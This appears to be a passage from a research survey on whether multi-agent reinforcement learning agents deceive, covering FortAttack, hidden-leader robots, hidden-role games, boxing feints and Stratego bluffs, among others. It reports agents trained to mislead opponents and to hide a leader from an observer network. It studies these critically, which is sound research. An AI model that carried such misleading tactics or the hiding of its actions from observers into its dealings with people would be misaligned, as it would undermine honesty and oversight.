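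Conversely, a lure can involve a real sacrifice and careful timing but bring almost no deception bonus. In one game from the paper, a player has an action that always earns nothing but leads the victim to open up, after which a second action earns a large prize $B$. Alternating the two earns $B/2$ per round on average, whereas always taking the best immediate payoff earns 1. The payoffs imply that a player who announced an almost even mixture of the two actions would earn nearly as much as one who alternated them, because opening up is the victim's best response to that mixture.

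Under this benchmark, which Ahmadi and colleagues chose, a player who mixes actions unpredictably is not deceiving anyone, even though earlier work on simplified poker treated bluffing as deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), by contrast, describes Solly, an agent that learned a reduced form of Liar's Poker through self-play, as an effective deceiver because its bids lead opponents to misjudge its hand. The evidence is Solly's results against elite human players, but bluffs can win without anyone believing them. Opponents who know what share of high bids are bluffs, but can't tell which, may judge the odds accurately and still lose.

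The bonus from deception is zero in some games and has no upper limit in others. Ahmadi and colleagues also drew payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and tested 500 games for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games with independent payoffs, and in zero-sum games it grew with the number of actions. Even against this simple victim, finding a sequence of moves that comes close to the best possible deception is computationally intractable in the worst case, so a learning algorithm may never find a rewarding deception even when one exists.

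A second recent model locates the victim's error in what it learns about its own actions. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026), a player improves by adding small random changes to its action and observing the results. Its opponent ties its own moves to those changes, so the player credits itself with effects that the opponent caused. If $J_1$ is the player's objective, its estimate of the direction in which to move becomes

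$$\nabla_1J_1+c\,\Gamma^{\top}\nabla_2J_1 .$$

The first term is the correct one, and the second is the error the opponent introduces, where $\Gamma$ describes how closely the two players' changes vary together and $c$ sets the strength. Making the changes smaller does not remove this error. Under certain conditions, play settles at a single new point, the "deceptive Nash equilibrium". This method cannot work in FortAttack because every agent draws its action independently, so in any given situation the random part of an attacker's choice is unrelated to the random part of a guard's.

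### The charge and the wait

Whether the split attack meets the functional standard depends on who counts as the signaller. The first condition requires that the guards' response benefit the signaller. The attackers on the right draw the guards' fire by charging, but they do not benefit from being shot at, and when a teammate enters on the left, only that teammate receives the high reward. The charge therefore meets the condition only if the whole team counts as one signaller.

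The lone attacker is a better candidate. It gains when the guards leave it alone, and its waiting would be the signal, since functional accounts cover omissions as well as actions. Guards observe every attacker's velocity, so they could have learned that an attacker standing still is less dangerous than one moving in. If so, its stillness would lead them to underestimate the threat. This is easy to check with the saved policies by placing an attacker at a fixed distance from the fort, varying only its velocity, and measuring whether the guards' probability of turning towards it changes.

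Later users of checkpoint 1600 also describe attackers that wait for a chance, so the behaviour recurs to some degree, which is one of the survey's three signs of functional deception. Nobody has measured the other two, which are whether waiting becomes more common when it is more rewarding and whether it changes what the guards do. Functional deception is therefore possible, but no one has shown it.

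The belief-based standard is harder to meet. The guards observe every position and have no memory, so they can't hold an outdated picture of the arena. They lack only knowledge of what the attackers will do next, and a false belief would have to be a wrong expectation about those actions. The network contains no explicit forecast to compare with what happens. One can only infer from a guard's actions how dangerous it considers each attacker.

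A guard can lose to the lone attacker even when its expectation is correct. Suppose that in a certain position, leaving the right uncovered would lose the fort in 60 games out of 100, and leaving the left uncovered would lose it in 20. A guard that can cover only one side should cover the right, and it will still lose 20 games out of 100 to the attacker on the left, despite having judged the risks correctly. It would be mistaken if the risk on the left were really 70 in 100 and it acted as though it were 20. The single sequence that Deka and Sycara published fits both cases, as do the attention weights.

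Whether the repeated-games account applies depends on what counts as a round. If each time step is a round, a guard could count the steps for which an attacker has stood still and conclude that it will stay there. FortAttack's guards can't do this because nothing carries over between steps. If each game is a round, the guards do retain something, because training against earlier attackers has shaped their network. The resulting habits may be out of date, and training can lead the attackers to exploit them. But to deceive the guards in this sense, the attackers would have to play one way for many games so that the guards learned the wrong habit, and then change tactics. PPO does not train them to do this, because each update only improves the attackers' results against guards that behave as they did in the latest batch.

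The attackers on the right most clearly fail to meet the intentional standard. They earn rewards for approaching, hitting guards and getting in themselves, so they would still have those reasons to charge if something else guaranteed that the guards would expect the attack from the right. By Ward's test, they therefore do not charge in order to create that expectation. They would do better if the guards paid them less attention. The lone attacker may be waiting until the guards are busy rather than trying to appear harmless.

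### Misled or overloaded?

The best argument for calling the attack deception is that a player can be deceived while seeing everything. When a footballer feints, the defender sees every movement correctly but misjudges the next one. The guards had learned to fire at whatever approached, which worked against earlier attackers. In the split attack, this habit concentrates their fire on the attackers that will not decide the game. The guards act as though the attack on the right were the whole attack, and they lose because it is only part of it. On this argument, they can count as deceived even though no forecast has been found in them, since we often infer what animals and people expect from what they do.

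The best argument against calling the diversion deception is that the guards may have faced more threats than they could answer. A chess player whose knight attacks the king and a rook at once wins the rook even if the opponent sees both threats, because the opponent can answer only one. FortAttack's guards are similarly limited, since a guard can't turn in the same step that it fires and needs time to reach the other side. If perfectly informed guards would also have lost, the actual guards' beliefs made no difference to the result.

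One could separate these explanations by testing the frozen attackers from checkpoint 1600 against three sets of guards, each with more knowledge than the last. The first set comes from the same checkpoint. The second is the first set after long further training against these attackers, which approximates a best response to an announced strategy. Guards in the third set train the same way but also see each attacker's chosen action before choosing their own. The success rates below are invented.

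| Guards | Attacks stopped | What the improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| As saved at checkpoint 1600 | 10% | |
| Trained further against these attackers | 40% | 30 points lost to wrong expectations or lack of practice |
| Also given the attackers' chosen actions | 55% | 15 points lost to unpredictability |

The remaining 45 percent of attacks would succeed mainly because the guards were too few or too slow. Only the 30 points in the second row could reflect deception in the belief-based sense, and some of those would come from better shooting. One could measure how many of those points came from practice in general by training another copy of the guards for just as long against the attackers from checkpoint 1240, then testing it against those from checkpoint 1600.

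The existing results don't show how much of the guards' failure came from expecting the wrong attack and how much came from standing in the wrong places. Their low win rate at checkpoint 1600 is consistent with any split between the two. Their recovery in the last phase suggests that earlier guards could have done better, but it doesn't separate the two causes.

"Diversion" is a reasonable description if the attackers on the right caused the opening, but nobody has tested whether they did. Calling it "deception" also makes a claim about what the guards expected, which nobody has measured. Calling it intentional deception conflicts with how the rewards work.

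### Hiding a leader from an observer

Deka, Luo and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that involved an enemy's belief about which robot was leading a team. In *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained six simulated robots to reach a goal whose location only the leader knew. The robots could not communicate, so the followers had to follow the leader's movements. An enemy that identified the leader could stop the mission by attacking it, and a leader is easy to spot because it usually travels in front.

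Deka and colleagues trained the system in three stages. First, the robots learned to reach the goal without hiding anything. Next, an artificial observer learned from recordings of these robots to identify the leader. It receives all positions up to the current moment, $O^t$, and gives each robot $i$ a probability $P(i\mid O^t)$ of being the leader. In the third stage, a new team trained with a penalty whenever the observer's most likely candidate was the real leader $L$. With $d_i^t$ for robot $i$'s distance from the goal, its reward was

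$$100\,(d_i^{t-1}-d_i^t)-\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_j P(j\mid O^t)=L\right].$$

The penalty applied to every robot, so the followers had an incentive to help the leader blend in. In FortAttack, by contrast, no reward depends on what a guard expects. Deka's thesis, which covers both projects, presents hiding the leader as a goal of the researchers and FortAttack's strategies as emerging from competition.

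When the team did not hide, the observer identified the leader with an accuracy of 0.99 over 100 games, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 for two other network designs and 0.20 for random guessing. (Guessing among six robots should average 0.17, and chance can explain the difference in a sample of 100.) In one example, the observer picked the right robot within 10 time steps, and with near certainty within 20. Against the team trained to hide, it failed in most cases, though Deka and colleagues show this only in a chart and give no exact accuracy. The hiding team still reached its goal, with a slight loss of efficiency.

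This result alone would be weak evidence. The observer had learned only from robots that did not hide, and it stopped learning before the hiding team began to train against it. The team could therefore succeed by finding movements that this one network had not been trained on. Training a new observer on recordings of the hiding team would check for this, but the study reports no such test.

The paper does include a test with people. For each of four navigation methods, about 30 people watched 50 videos of identical-looking robots and tried to identify the leader, giving about 1,500 answers per method. They earned more for answers that were both correct and quick. People scored lowest, were least accurate and felt least confident with the new method, although the exact accuracies again appear only in a chart. An older method, which other researchers had tuned to fool one artificial observer,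 hid the leader from people less well than a team that made no attempt to hide it. Fooling one network evidently doesn't guarantee fooling other observers, so the human result is the more valuable of the two.

The results also don't show whether the observers were misled or only unsure. The penalty for a correct guess is the same whether the guess is confident or hesitant, and the team avoids it whenever the guess is wrong. In one sequence, a follower moves ahead of the group while the leader travels behind, which could make people believe that the follower is leading. But the human observers' low confidence fits camouflage better. Accuracy well below one in six would be evidence of a false belief, while accuracy close to one in six would suggest that people were guessing.

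*On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies* (2025), which cites both the FortAttack paper and the hidden-leader study, considers an adversary that interacts with the robots, rather than only watching them, to find out which one leads. Camouflage that works on video might fail against such an adversary, because followers have to respond to the leader to reach the goal.

### Paying agents to mislead

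In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, players have secret loyalties that others try to work out. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built such a game for learning agents and gave them an extra reward for misleading other players about their role. Their method, Bayesian belief manipulation, uses the fact that an action is evidence about the player who takes it. Suppose a friend would help with a task with probability 0.4 and an enemy with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, seeing someone help multiplies the odds that they are a friend by four. An enemy that helps therefore misleads the others about its role and earns the extra reward.

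This design allows a more exact test than the study of hidden leaders, because researchers can observe the players' beliefs. Suppose two of six players are enemies. An onlooker who knew only this would give each player a one-in-three chance of being an enemy. If an enemy merely concealed its role, the onlooker's estimate for it should stay close to one third. If the estimate fell to 0.15, watching the game would have made the onlooker's belief about that player less accurate.

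Aitchison and colleagues report that agents trained with their method deceive other agents and also perform better. The agents were rewarded for misleading others, so this does not show that a reward for winning alone would have produced deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* describes deception as an "emergent property of optimization under partial observability and social reward". FortAttack's guards observe everything, and its rewards have no social component, so deception is less likely there than in a hidden-role game.

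*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* places the method of Aitchison and colleagues in its lowest risk category because the method needs a closed environment, a fixed set of actions, and beliefs that researchers can observe. These restrictions also make the victims' beliefs measurable. FortAttack has a fixed set of actions, but its guards have no readable beliefs.

### Punches that stop halfway

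The third approach builds the deceptive movement in advance. Liu and Peng (2024), in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, observe that most attacks have three parts. In a punch, the arm stretches out, makes contact and returns. Their program makes a feint from pieces of a real punch, so it resembles one, but leaves out the contact. In one template, the arm goes partway out and returns by the same path, so the movement is the same forwards and backwards, like a palindrome. A second template does the same with the final part of the punch, and a third joins two similar postures and drops the movement between them.

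A feint earns nothing by itself, so the program pairs it with a real attack. In the example that Liu and Peng illustrate, a boxer fakes a punch to the head, the opponent raises its guard, and the boxer hits it in the waist. The timing has to satisfy

$$t_{\text{defence ends}}<t_{\text{second punch lands}}<t_{\text{opponent's punch lands}}.$$

A feint fails if it is so short that the opponent is still defending when the second punch arrives, or so long that the opponent hits first.

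The player learns when to use these combinations. A separate policy composes candidates, which the program tries out in simulation and scores. Writing $r_t$ for the game reward at each step, the short-term part of the score is

$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{feint}}\alpha_t r_t+\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{follow-up}}\alpha'_t r_t ,$$

with small weights $\alpha_t$ and large weights $\alpha'_t$. The total score also counts later rewards and adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar combinations of situations and actions. If the candidate scores higher than the player's ordinary policy would over the same period, the player carries it out in the real game.

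Liu and Peng tested this in a boxing game with 22 types of movement, built on the same simulator as FortAttack. In one-on-one fights without feints, the two players ended with similar rewards under three of four learning algorithms, and the fourth gave one player an unstable lead. When one player could feint, it earned clearly more than its opponent under all four. In fights of three against three, the one player that could feint earned more than its opponents and its teammates. Liu and Peng plot these gains without error bars and explain that the exact values were not their main concern, so the size and reliability of the advantage are uncertain.

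In a different test, a six-player game based on policies for the strategy game StarCraft II, the reported exploitability was about 0.049 for players with feints and 0.097 for players without. This measure differs somewhat from exploitability in the previous section because it uses the method's own scoring formula, which includes the bonus for unfamiliar situations. The feinting players did better by that formula, but opponents would not necessarily find them harder to beat.

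The boxing results have a more basic weakness as evidence of deception. The player with feints also had a second policy and could try out sequences of moves before committing to one. Its rivals had neither, so part of its advantage may have come from planning ahead. A control player with the same planning, but with ordinary punches in place of broken-off ones, would show how much the feints contributed. Liu and Peng also do not report how often opponents defended the wrong part of the body. A feint, as defined here, has to provoke a response. The templates guarantee that a movement starts and then stops, but readers can only infer from the reward curves whether it provoked one.

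### What FortAttack would have to measure

| Case | What the agents earn rewards for | Whose belief the study measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortAttack's split attack | Approaching, hitting guards, entering the fort | Nobody's; one guard's attention weights serve as illustration | None |
| Hidden leader | Reaching the goal and avoiding a correct guess by the observer | A trained observer's and that of human viewers | Teams using other methods, and random guessing |
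| Hidden roles | Game score and misleading others about roles | The other players' | Agents without the extra reward |
| Boxing feints | Landing punches, with a bonus for unfamiliar situations | Nobody's | Players without feints |

FortAttack's designers did not reward the attackers for misleading the guards, so if the split attack did mislead them, competition alone was enough to produce that behavior. This is an advantage over the three planned cases, in which the researchers either rewarded the deceptive effect or supplied the movements. But because FortAttack's designers were not trying to produce misleading behavior, they had no reason to record the agents' beliefs.

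The observer from the hidden-leader study could supply the missing measurement. It has only 936 trainable parameters and works with any number of agents. Researchers could train it on games with the attackers of checkpoint 1240 to predict which attacker will reach the fort first, then test it on split attacks from checkpoint 1600. Suppose it gave the waiting attacker a 5 percent chance in positions where that attacker got in first in 30 percent of games. A second observer, trained on games from checkpoint 1600, would show whether the positions alone allow a better prediction. If it also gave 5 percent, the error would come from the observer's design rather than the attackers' behaviour. A clear difference between the two predictions would show that the split attack can mislead an observer trained on outdated games. Extending this conclusion to the guards would also require evidence that they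 turn and fire as if they made the same predictions as the first observer.

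## Feints and lures in large games, robot football and drone pursuit

An observer trained on FortAttack games could show what the attackers' positions suggest to an outsider, but not what a guard's own network represents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) examined both the behaviour of agents and the information inside their networks in a much larger game, capture the flag. They used a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena, in which two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by picking up the flag in the opposing base and carrying it home, provided its own team's flag is there. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base. Each agent sees only its own first-person view, so opponents are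 often out of sight.

### Finding tactics without naming them first

Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games, each with teammates and opponents of similar skill. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one result after 4,500 actions gives too little guidance. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. Reinforcement learning improved each agent's play under its table, while a slower evolutionary process copied and altered the tables of agents that won more often, so the designers did not have to decide how much each event was worth.

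To find out which tactics had emerged, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded 1,000 games for each kind of agent against scripted opponents.
2. They cut the games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described every step by 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether a teammate was visible or who held each flag.
3. A neural network compressed the 1,680 values of each clip into 128 numbers.
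4. A clustering procedure sorted the clips into 32 groups by similarity.
5. The researchers interpreted the groups and counted how often each occurred at different points in training.

Agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they followed teammates very often, but they later mostly stopped. They defended their home base more often towards the end, when the evolved penalty for the opposing team capturing the flag had also doubled. These trends come from counts over many games, whereas the evidence for FortAttack's phases is reward curves and a few sampled sequences.

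None of the behaviours that Jaderberg and colleagues name is a feint, and their method would probably have missed one. A feint can last longer than two seconds, which would put its start and its change of direction in different clips. The features also describe the game from one agent's side, so a clip of an agent running left and then right looks much the same whether or not an opponent followed it. Finding feints would require longer clips that include the opponent's movements, and a check that the opponent responded before the agent turned.

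The study also tested whether the agents' networks represented 200 yes-or-no facts about the past, present and near future, such as whether the agent would soon be in the opponents' base. For each fact, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the network's internal state. The same method could test whether a FortAttack guard's internal state predicts that the next attacker will enter from the left. If it did and the guard still turned right, a missing forecast would not explain the failure. However, a successful classifier would show only that the information is present, not that the guard uses it.

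Two professional game testers found a weakness that was not apparent from the statistics. They practised against a fixed pair of agents on one map, and after six hours they won consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them, which is sneaking as this report uses the term. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 percent of the time.

### StarCraft II and the missing count

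StarCraft II also hides information, since players see only the areas around their own units and buildings. An army can therefore threaten one base and then attack another. Commentators often credit AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system from 2019, with feints of this kind. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaStar's training as a method inspired by PSRO, in which several agents learned at the same time against a changing mixture of all their policies. A feint could well emerge from such training, because many of the opponents would respond to troops they could see.

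The claim that AlphaStar feints seems to rest on viewers' interpretations of particular games, and no count of its feints appears to exist. To count them, researchers would need to fix a rule in advance. For example, they could count a feint whenever an army approaches one base, the opponent's units move to meet it, the army turns back, and the main attack arrives somewhere else within a set time. They would also need to separate feints from ordinary retreats, since an army may turn back only because it has met a stronger one.

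Wins can't replace such a count, because feints could have contributed to many of them or to none. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for another real-time strategy game with hidden information and rewarded it only for winning or losing. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

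### Stratego: bluffs that good play requires

The evidence of deception is stronger in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see where the opposing pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both are revealed and the weaker one is removed. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the strongest piece, the 10, if it attacks first.

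DeepNash, the Stratego agent that Perolat and colleagues built, learned by self-play and won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the online platform Gravon. They describe three bluffs from these matches:

- DeepNash chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece, as a player might do with the 10. The opponent drew the Scout next to its own Spy, attacked with the Spy and lost it.
- DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10 in a way that the opponent apparently took for a bluff by a weaker piece. The opponent attacked with an 8 and lost it.
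- DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it could pass for a Spy. A few moves later, this allowed DeepNash to capture a 5 with a 7.

Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer might naturally describe the play that way. They do not report how often DeepNash bluffed or how often its bluffs worked.

The opponents' moves are still better evidence of a mistaken belief than anything in FortAttack, since attacking with a Spy makes little sense unless the target might be the 10. But an opponent can lose its Spy even when it judges the odds correctly. Suppose a captured 10 is worth four times as much as a lost Spy, and $x$ is the probability that the chasing piece is the 10. Attacking then pays if

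$$4x>1-x,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad x>0.2 .$$

If the chasing piece is the 10 in one game out of four, the opponent should attack with its Spy every time, even though it will lose the Spy in the other three. These values are invented, but they show why one successful bluff does not prove that the victim misjudged its chances.

DeepNash learned to vary its play through a method called regularised Nash dynamics, which stops strategies from circling. For each player $i$, let $c_i=\ln\pi_i(a_i)-\ln\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a_i)$ compare the probability of the chosen action under the current policy with its probability under a reference policy. With $j$ for the opponent and $\eta$ for the strength of the adjustment, the reward becomes

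$$\tilde r_i=r_i+\eta\,(c_j-c_i).$$

A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, so its policy cannot shift entirely to whatever currently works best. Training converges to a fixed point, which becomes the next reference policy, and the process repeats.

In the invented game with two guard formations and two attacks, the guard uses the front block in 36 percent of games at equilibrium, and the attacker rushes in 55 percent. Ordinary gradual learning keeps circling these values and never settles. With $\eta=0.2$ and an even mixture as the first reference, the new method settles at about 39 and 46 percent. The next three rounds give 34 and 50, 33 and 54, and 35 and 56 percent. In Stratego, the same pressure against predictable play can make bluffing worthwhile.

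### What the stronger Stratego agent adds

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present Ataraxos, a much stronger and cheaper Stratego agent. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. They also question how much DeepNash's results on Gravon show, because most players had left the platform by 2022 and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. Its bluffs on Gravon may therefore have worked partly because its opponents there were weaker or less suspicious than the best players.

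Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces hard to identify from their movements. They also thought it used some bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider too risky. These are impressions, and Sokota and colleagues give no bluffing rate. They report that Ataraxos surrounds its flag with bombs in about two-thirds of its setups, so an opponent who finds a cluster of bombs cannot be sure that the flag is behind it. This figure measures unpredictability, but doesn't show how often Ataraxos surrounds another piece with bombs as a decoy.

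Ataraxos estimates the opponent's hidden pieces with a belief network, which learned from millions of positions how pieces of each type tend to be placed and moved. When the researchers replaced its estimates with those that would be correct against a player who acts at random, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2218 to 2148. On the usual rating scale, a 70-point gap means scoring about 60 percent against the weaker version. The uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap slightly, but the result suggests that even good Stratego players give away useful information through their setups and moves.

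The same network could measure bluffs. Suppose it gives an unrevealed Scout a 5 percent chance of being the 10, and the estimate rises to 30 percent when the Scout starts to chase an 8. The chase has then raised the probability that the network assigns to a false conclusion. If the estimate stays near 5 percent, the player has only concealed the piece. The measurement would also have to include chases by the real 10, because if three in ten such chasers are the 10, a 30 percent estimate is correct on average.

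### A lure in robot football

In football, as in FortAttack, the deceiver's movements are visible. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* describes a lure by two four-legged attackers against one defender. The attacker with the ball waits, the defender comes closer, and the other attacker moves ahead to receive a pass and shoot. The lure would be a diversion in the sense used here if the wait caused the defender to leave the receiver free.

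The robots first learned to walk, dribble and kick. A separate policy then learned to choose one of these skills, or to stop, and a direction every 0.2 seconds. Attackers and defenders trained in turn. While one side learned, it met opponents drawn at random from the other side's saved policies, and the researchers tracked its score,

$$s=\text{share of wins}+0.5\times\text{share of draws}.$$

Once the score passed a threshold, such as 0.8 in the one-against-one game, the researchers saved the policy and switched to training the other side. The lure example pairs attackers from the 15th iteration with the defender from the 10th. In a later example, an attacker blocks the defender's path so that its teammate can get past with the ball, which requires no mistaken belief.

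The rewards make it unlikely that the designers built in the lure. Attackers were rewarded for moving the ball forward and penalised when an opponent was near it, so waiting for the defender to approach immediately reduced their reward. But the first opponents in training included a scripted defender that always walked towards the ball, and any attacker can draw such a defender out of position. The attackers may have learned to wait against this defender and kept doing it.

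The lure appeared only in simulation. On a real field of 10 by 8 metres, the robots used onboard sensors and computers and showed other skills. Two attackers passed and scored against the scripted ball-chaser, and a trained defender intercepted the ball and counterattacked. In one-against-one games, an attacker bounced the ball off a wall into the goal. Because the scripted defender follows the ball, a pass leaves it behind whether or not the attackers lured it first, so the real-world pass is not evidence that the lure transferred.

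The attackers won 89.2 percent of 1,000 simulated games against the ball-chaser, but this does not show how much the lure contributed. One could test this by restarting the game when the attacker begins to wait, making it dribble forward instead, and comparing how far the defender ends up from the receiver in each case.

### The evader that flies behind its pursuer

A drone-pursuit study offers evidence from real flights. In Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, one drone tries to keep another within a forward-facing field of view 60 degrees wide and high and 3 metres deep. With $d$ for the distance between them in metres, the main rewards per step are

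$$r_{\text{pursuer}}=6-\tilde d,\qquad r_{\text{evader}}=6+\tilde d,$$

where $\tilde d=d$ if the evader is in view and $\tilde d=6$ otherwise. An evader in view at 2 metres earns 8 points, and one out of view earns 12 however close it is. Slipping behind the pursuer therefore pays as well as flying to the far side of the arena.

In simulation, the evader learned to dash past a scripted pursuer towards its rear, slow briefly while the pursuer turned, then circle outside its view. Tang and colleagues attribute the tactic's success to the pursuer's slow turning. The tactic can work without giving the pursuer a false belief, because the pursuer may know where the evader is and still turn too slowly. The scripted pursuer was also weak. It moved at no more than 0.5 metres per second and kept the learned evaders in view only 5 to 12 percent of the time. At the end of two joint training runs, learned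 pursuers kept the evaders they had trained with in view 91 and 79 percent of the time.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether later policies could still cope with old opponents, which nobody has done for FortAttack. They paired pursuers and evaders saved at different points in the same run. Pursuers saved after 10,000 updates kept the evaders from that point in view 73 and 71 percent of the time in the two runs. The final pursuers kept the same evaders in view only 54 and 43 percent of the time. The evaders also became easier for the scripted pursuer to follow, which had them in view 4 percent of the time after 2,000 updates and 12 percent at the end. Newer policies had therefore lost some useful responses, but this doesn't prove that they had returned to earlier tactics.

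After preliminary tests, Tang and colleagues selected one trained pursuer-evader pair and flew it ten times with real drones in a small motion-capture arena. The evader was in view 64 percent of the time, the same as in matching simulations, though the real flights varied more. In one six-second excerpt, the evader dashes towards the boundary, reverses and flies behind the pursuer. This resembles a feint, but the evader may have turned back only because it was running out of space. The researchers do not report how often the manoeuvre occurred. One could test whether it is a feint by removing the initial dash in simulation and seeing whether the pursuer still leaves its rear open.

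### Three nets and few encirclements

Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three pursuer drones in simulation to catch one evader, with a net under each pursuer. Every drone observed the positions and velocities of all the others. The pursuers usually attacked one after another. One sped up for a first attempt while the other two approached more slowly, ready to try if it failed. They also pushed the evader towards the edge of its permitted area and anticipated that it would not cross. Gavin and Bronz write that the pursuers encircled the evader in few games, but give no figure.

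The rewards help explain the staggered attempts. Every pursuer earns 10 points when any of them catches the evader, so a pursuer that misses still benefits if its attempt sets up a teammate. FortAttack's attackers had no such incentive. A collision between pursuers carries a 10-point penalty and ends the game, which also discourages them from closing in together. Gavin and Bronz suggest two reasons for the lack of encirclement. The evader was simple at the start of training, so the pursuers may have learned direct attacks and been slow to replace them. It was also confined to a small central area, which already limited its escape routes. Training in a larger area and counting encirclements would test the second explanation.

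Both sides trained by prioritised fictitious self-play, a variant associated with AlphaStar that selects difficult old opponents more often. If $\rho(e)$ is the learner's score against a saved opponent $e$, between 0 and 1, the probability of selecting that opponent is

$$P(e)=\frac{(1-\rho(e))^2}{\sum_{e'}(1-\rho(e'))^2}.$$

An opponent against which the learner scores 0.5 therefore appears 25 times as often as one against which it scores 0.9. Half of the games used this rule, and the other half were played against the newest opponent.

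The pursuers trained in this way caught their own evader in 88.4 percent of 10,000 games, while pursuers trained only against the newest opponent caught the same evader in 22.5 percent. This comparison favours the first team, which had trained against earlier versions of that evader. But the first team also did better against the second team's evader, catching it in 93.3 percent of games compared with the second team's 50.9 percent. Tang and colleagues found no such advantage. In their game, training against the newest opponent gave the best average results for both roles with the same amount of experience, although they compared only two training runs per method. The value of training against old opponents evidently depends on the game as well as on the training method.

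### What position maps reveal

In an earlier pursuit study, *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) examined whether an agent's movements reveal which opponents it faces. They trained three pursuers and one evader with MADDPG in a simple two-dimensional arena, then froze the evader's policy and tested it against the trained pursuers and four scripted teams. A scripted "chaser" heads for the evader's current position, while an "interceptor" heads for the point where it can cut the evader off. The scripted teams had from zero to three interceptors.

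The researchers divided the arena into squares and, for each of 5,000 games, measured how long the evader spent in each square. A classifier identified the opposing team from the resulting heatmaps with up to 98.7 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This test resembles the one proposed earlier for FortAttack's checkpoints, but it identifies the opponents from the evader's response to them. Sharma and colleagues leave assigning roles to the members of a team to future work.

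Against the scripted teams, the evader circled at two typical distances from the centre, both smaller than its usual distance against the pursuers it had trained with. Sharma and colleagues conclude that its policy contains several strategies, including some that never appeared against those pursuers. The evader could instead be following one rule, such as keeping away from the nearest pursuer, that produces different circles when the pursuers move differently.

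Heatmaps discard the order of events, so they are unsuitable for finding feints. An evader leaves the same heatmap whether it flies a loop clockwise or anticlockwise at the same speed. Identifying a diversion requires a record of the actions of at least two agents and of the opponent's response between those actions.

### The studies side by side

In the table, "selected examples" means chosen videos, image sequences or matches, and "statistics" means counts or rates over many games. In a "controlled test", researchers changed one condition and compared the results.

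| Study | What each side can see | Reward | Scale | Tactic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, evolved creatures | Most do not respond to the rival | Being closer to a cube than the rival | One against one | Pinning the rival, covering the cube | Selected examples |
| Mitri and colleagues, food search | Lights; food recognisable only up close | Time near food, minus time near poison | Ten robots, 500 generations | Withholding a signal | Statistics |
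| Wagner and Arkin, hiding robot | Seeker sees only the markers left behind | None; deception programmed | 20 robot trials and simulations | False trail | Controlled test in simulation |
| Lowe and colleagues, physical deception | All positions; adversary does not know the target | Reaching the target, keeping the adversary away | Two or four against one | Covering decoys | Statistics |
| Ghiya and Sycara, physical deception | Adversary follows the agents' positions | Covering landmarks, misleading the adversary | Small teams against one | Staying slightly off the target | Controlled test |
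| Bansal and colleagues, wrestling and penalties | The opponent's body | Winning, with temporary help | One against one | Sidestep, possible feint | Selected examples |
| Baker and colleagues, hide-and-seek | Only what is in view | Staying hidden or finding hiders | Up to three against three, hundreds of millions of games | Shelters, ramps, box surfing | Statistics and controlled tests |
| Deka and Sycara, FortAttack | Everything | Reaching or holding the fort, hits, progress | Five against five, one to two days on a laptop | Sneaking, split attack | Selected examples and reward curves |
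| Deka and colleagues, hidden leader | Observer sees positions; only the leader knows the goal | Reaching the goal, avoiding a correct guess | Six robots | Camouflage | Controlled test with human viewers |
| Aitchison and colleagues, hidden roles | Other players' roles are hidden | Game score, misleading others | Small group game | Misleading actions | Controlled test |
| Liu and Peng, boxing | The opponent's movements | Landing punches, trying unfamiliar situations | Up to three against three | Feints built from templates | Controlled test, but planning also differed |
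| Jaderberg and colleagues, capture the flag | First-person view | Evolved rewards that favour winning | Two against two, 450,000 games | Base camping, home defence | Statistics |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Areas near own units and buildings | Winning, with human games used in training | Full commercial game | Claimed feints | Selected examples |
| Perolat and colleagues, Stratego | Positions, but not types, of hidden pieces | Winning | 5.5 billion games | Bluffs | Selected examples |
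| Sokota and colleagues, Stratego | Positions, but not types, of hidden pieces | Winning | 163 million games | Bluffs, varied setups | Players' impressions; statistics on setups |
| *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* | Positions of players and ball | Goals, ball progress | Two against one | Lure and pass | Selected examples in simulation |
| Tang and colleagues, drone pursuit | Opponent's position only when in view | Keeping or breaking visual contact | One against one, ten real flights | Flanking | Selected examples; statistics on visibility |
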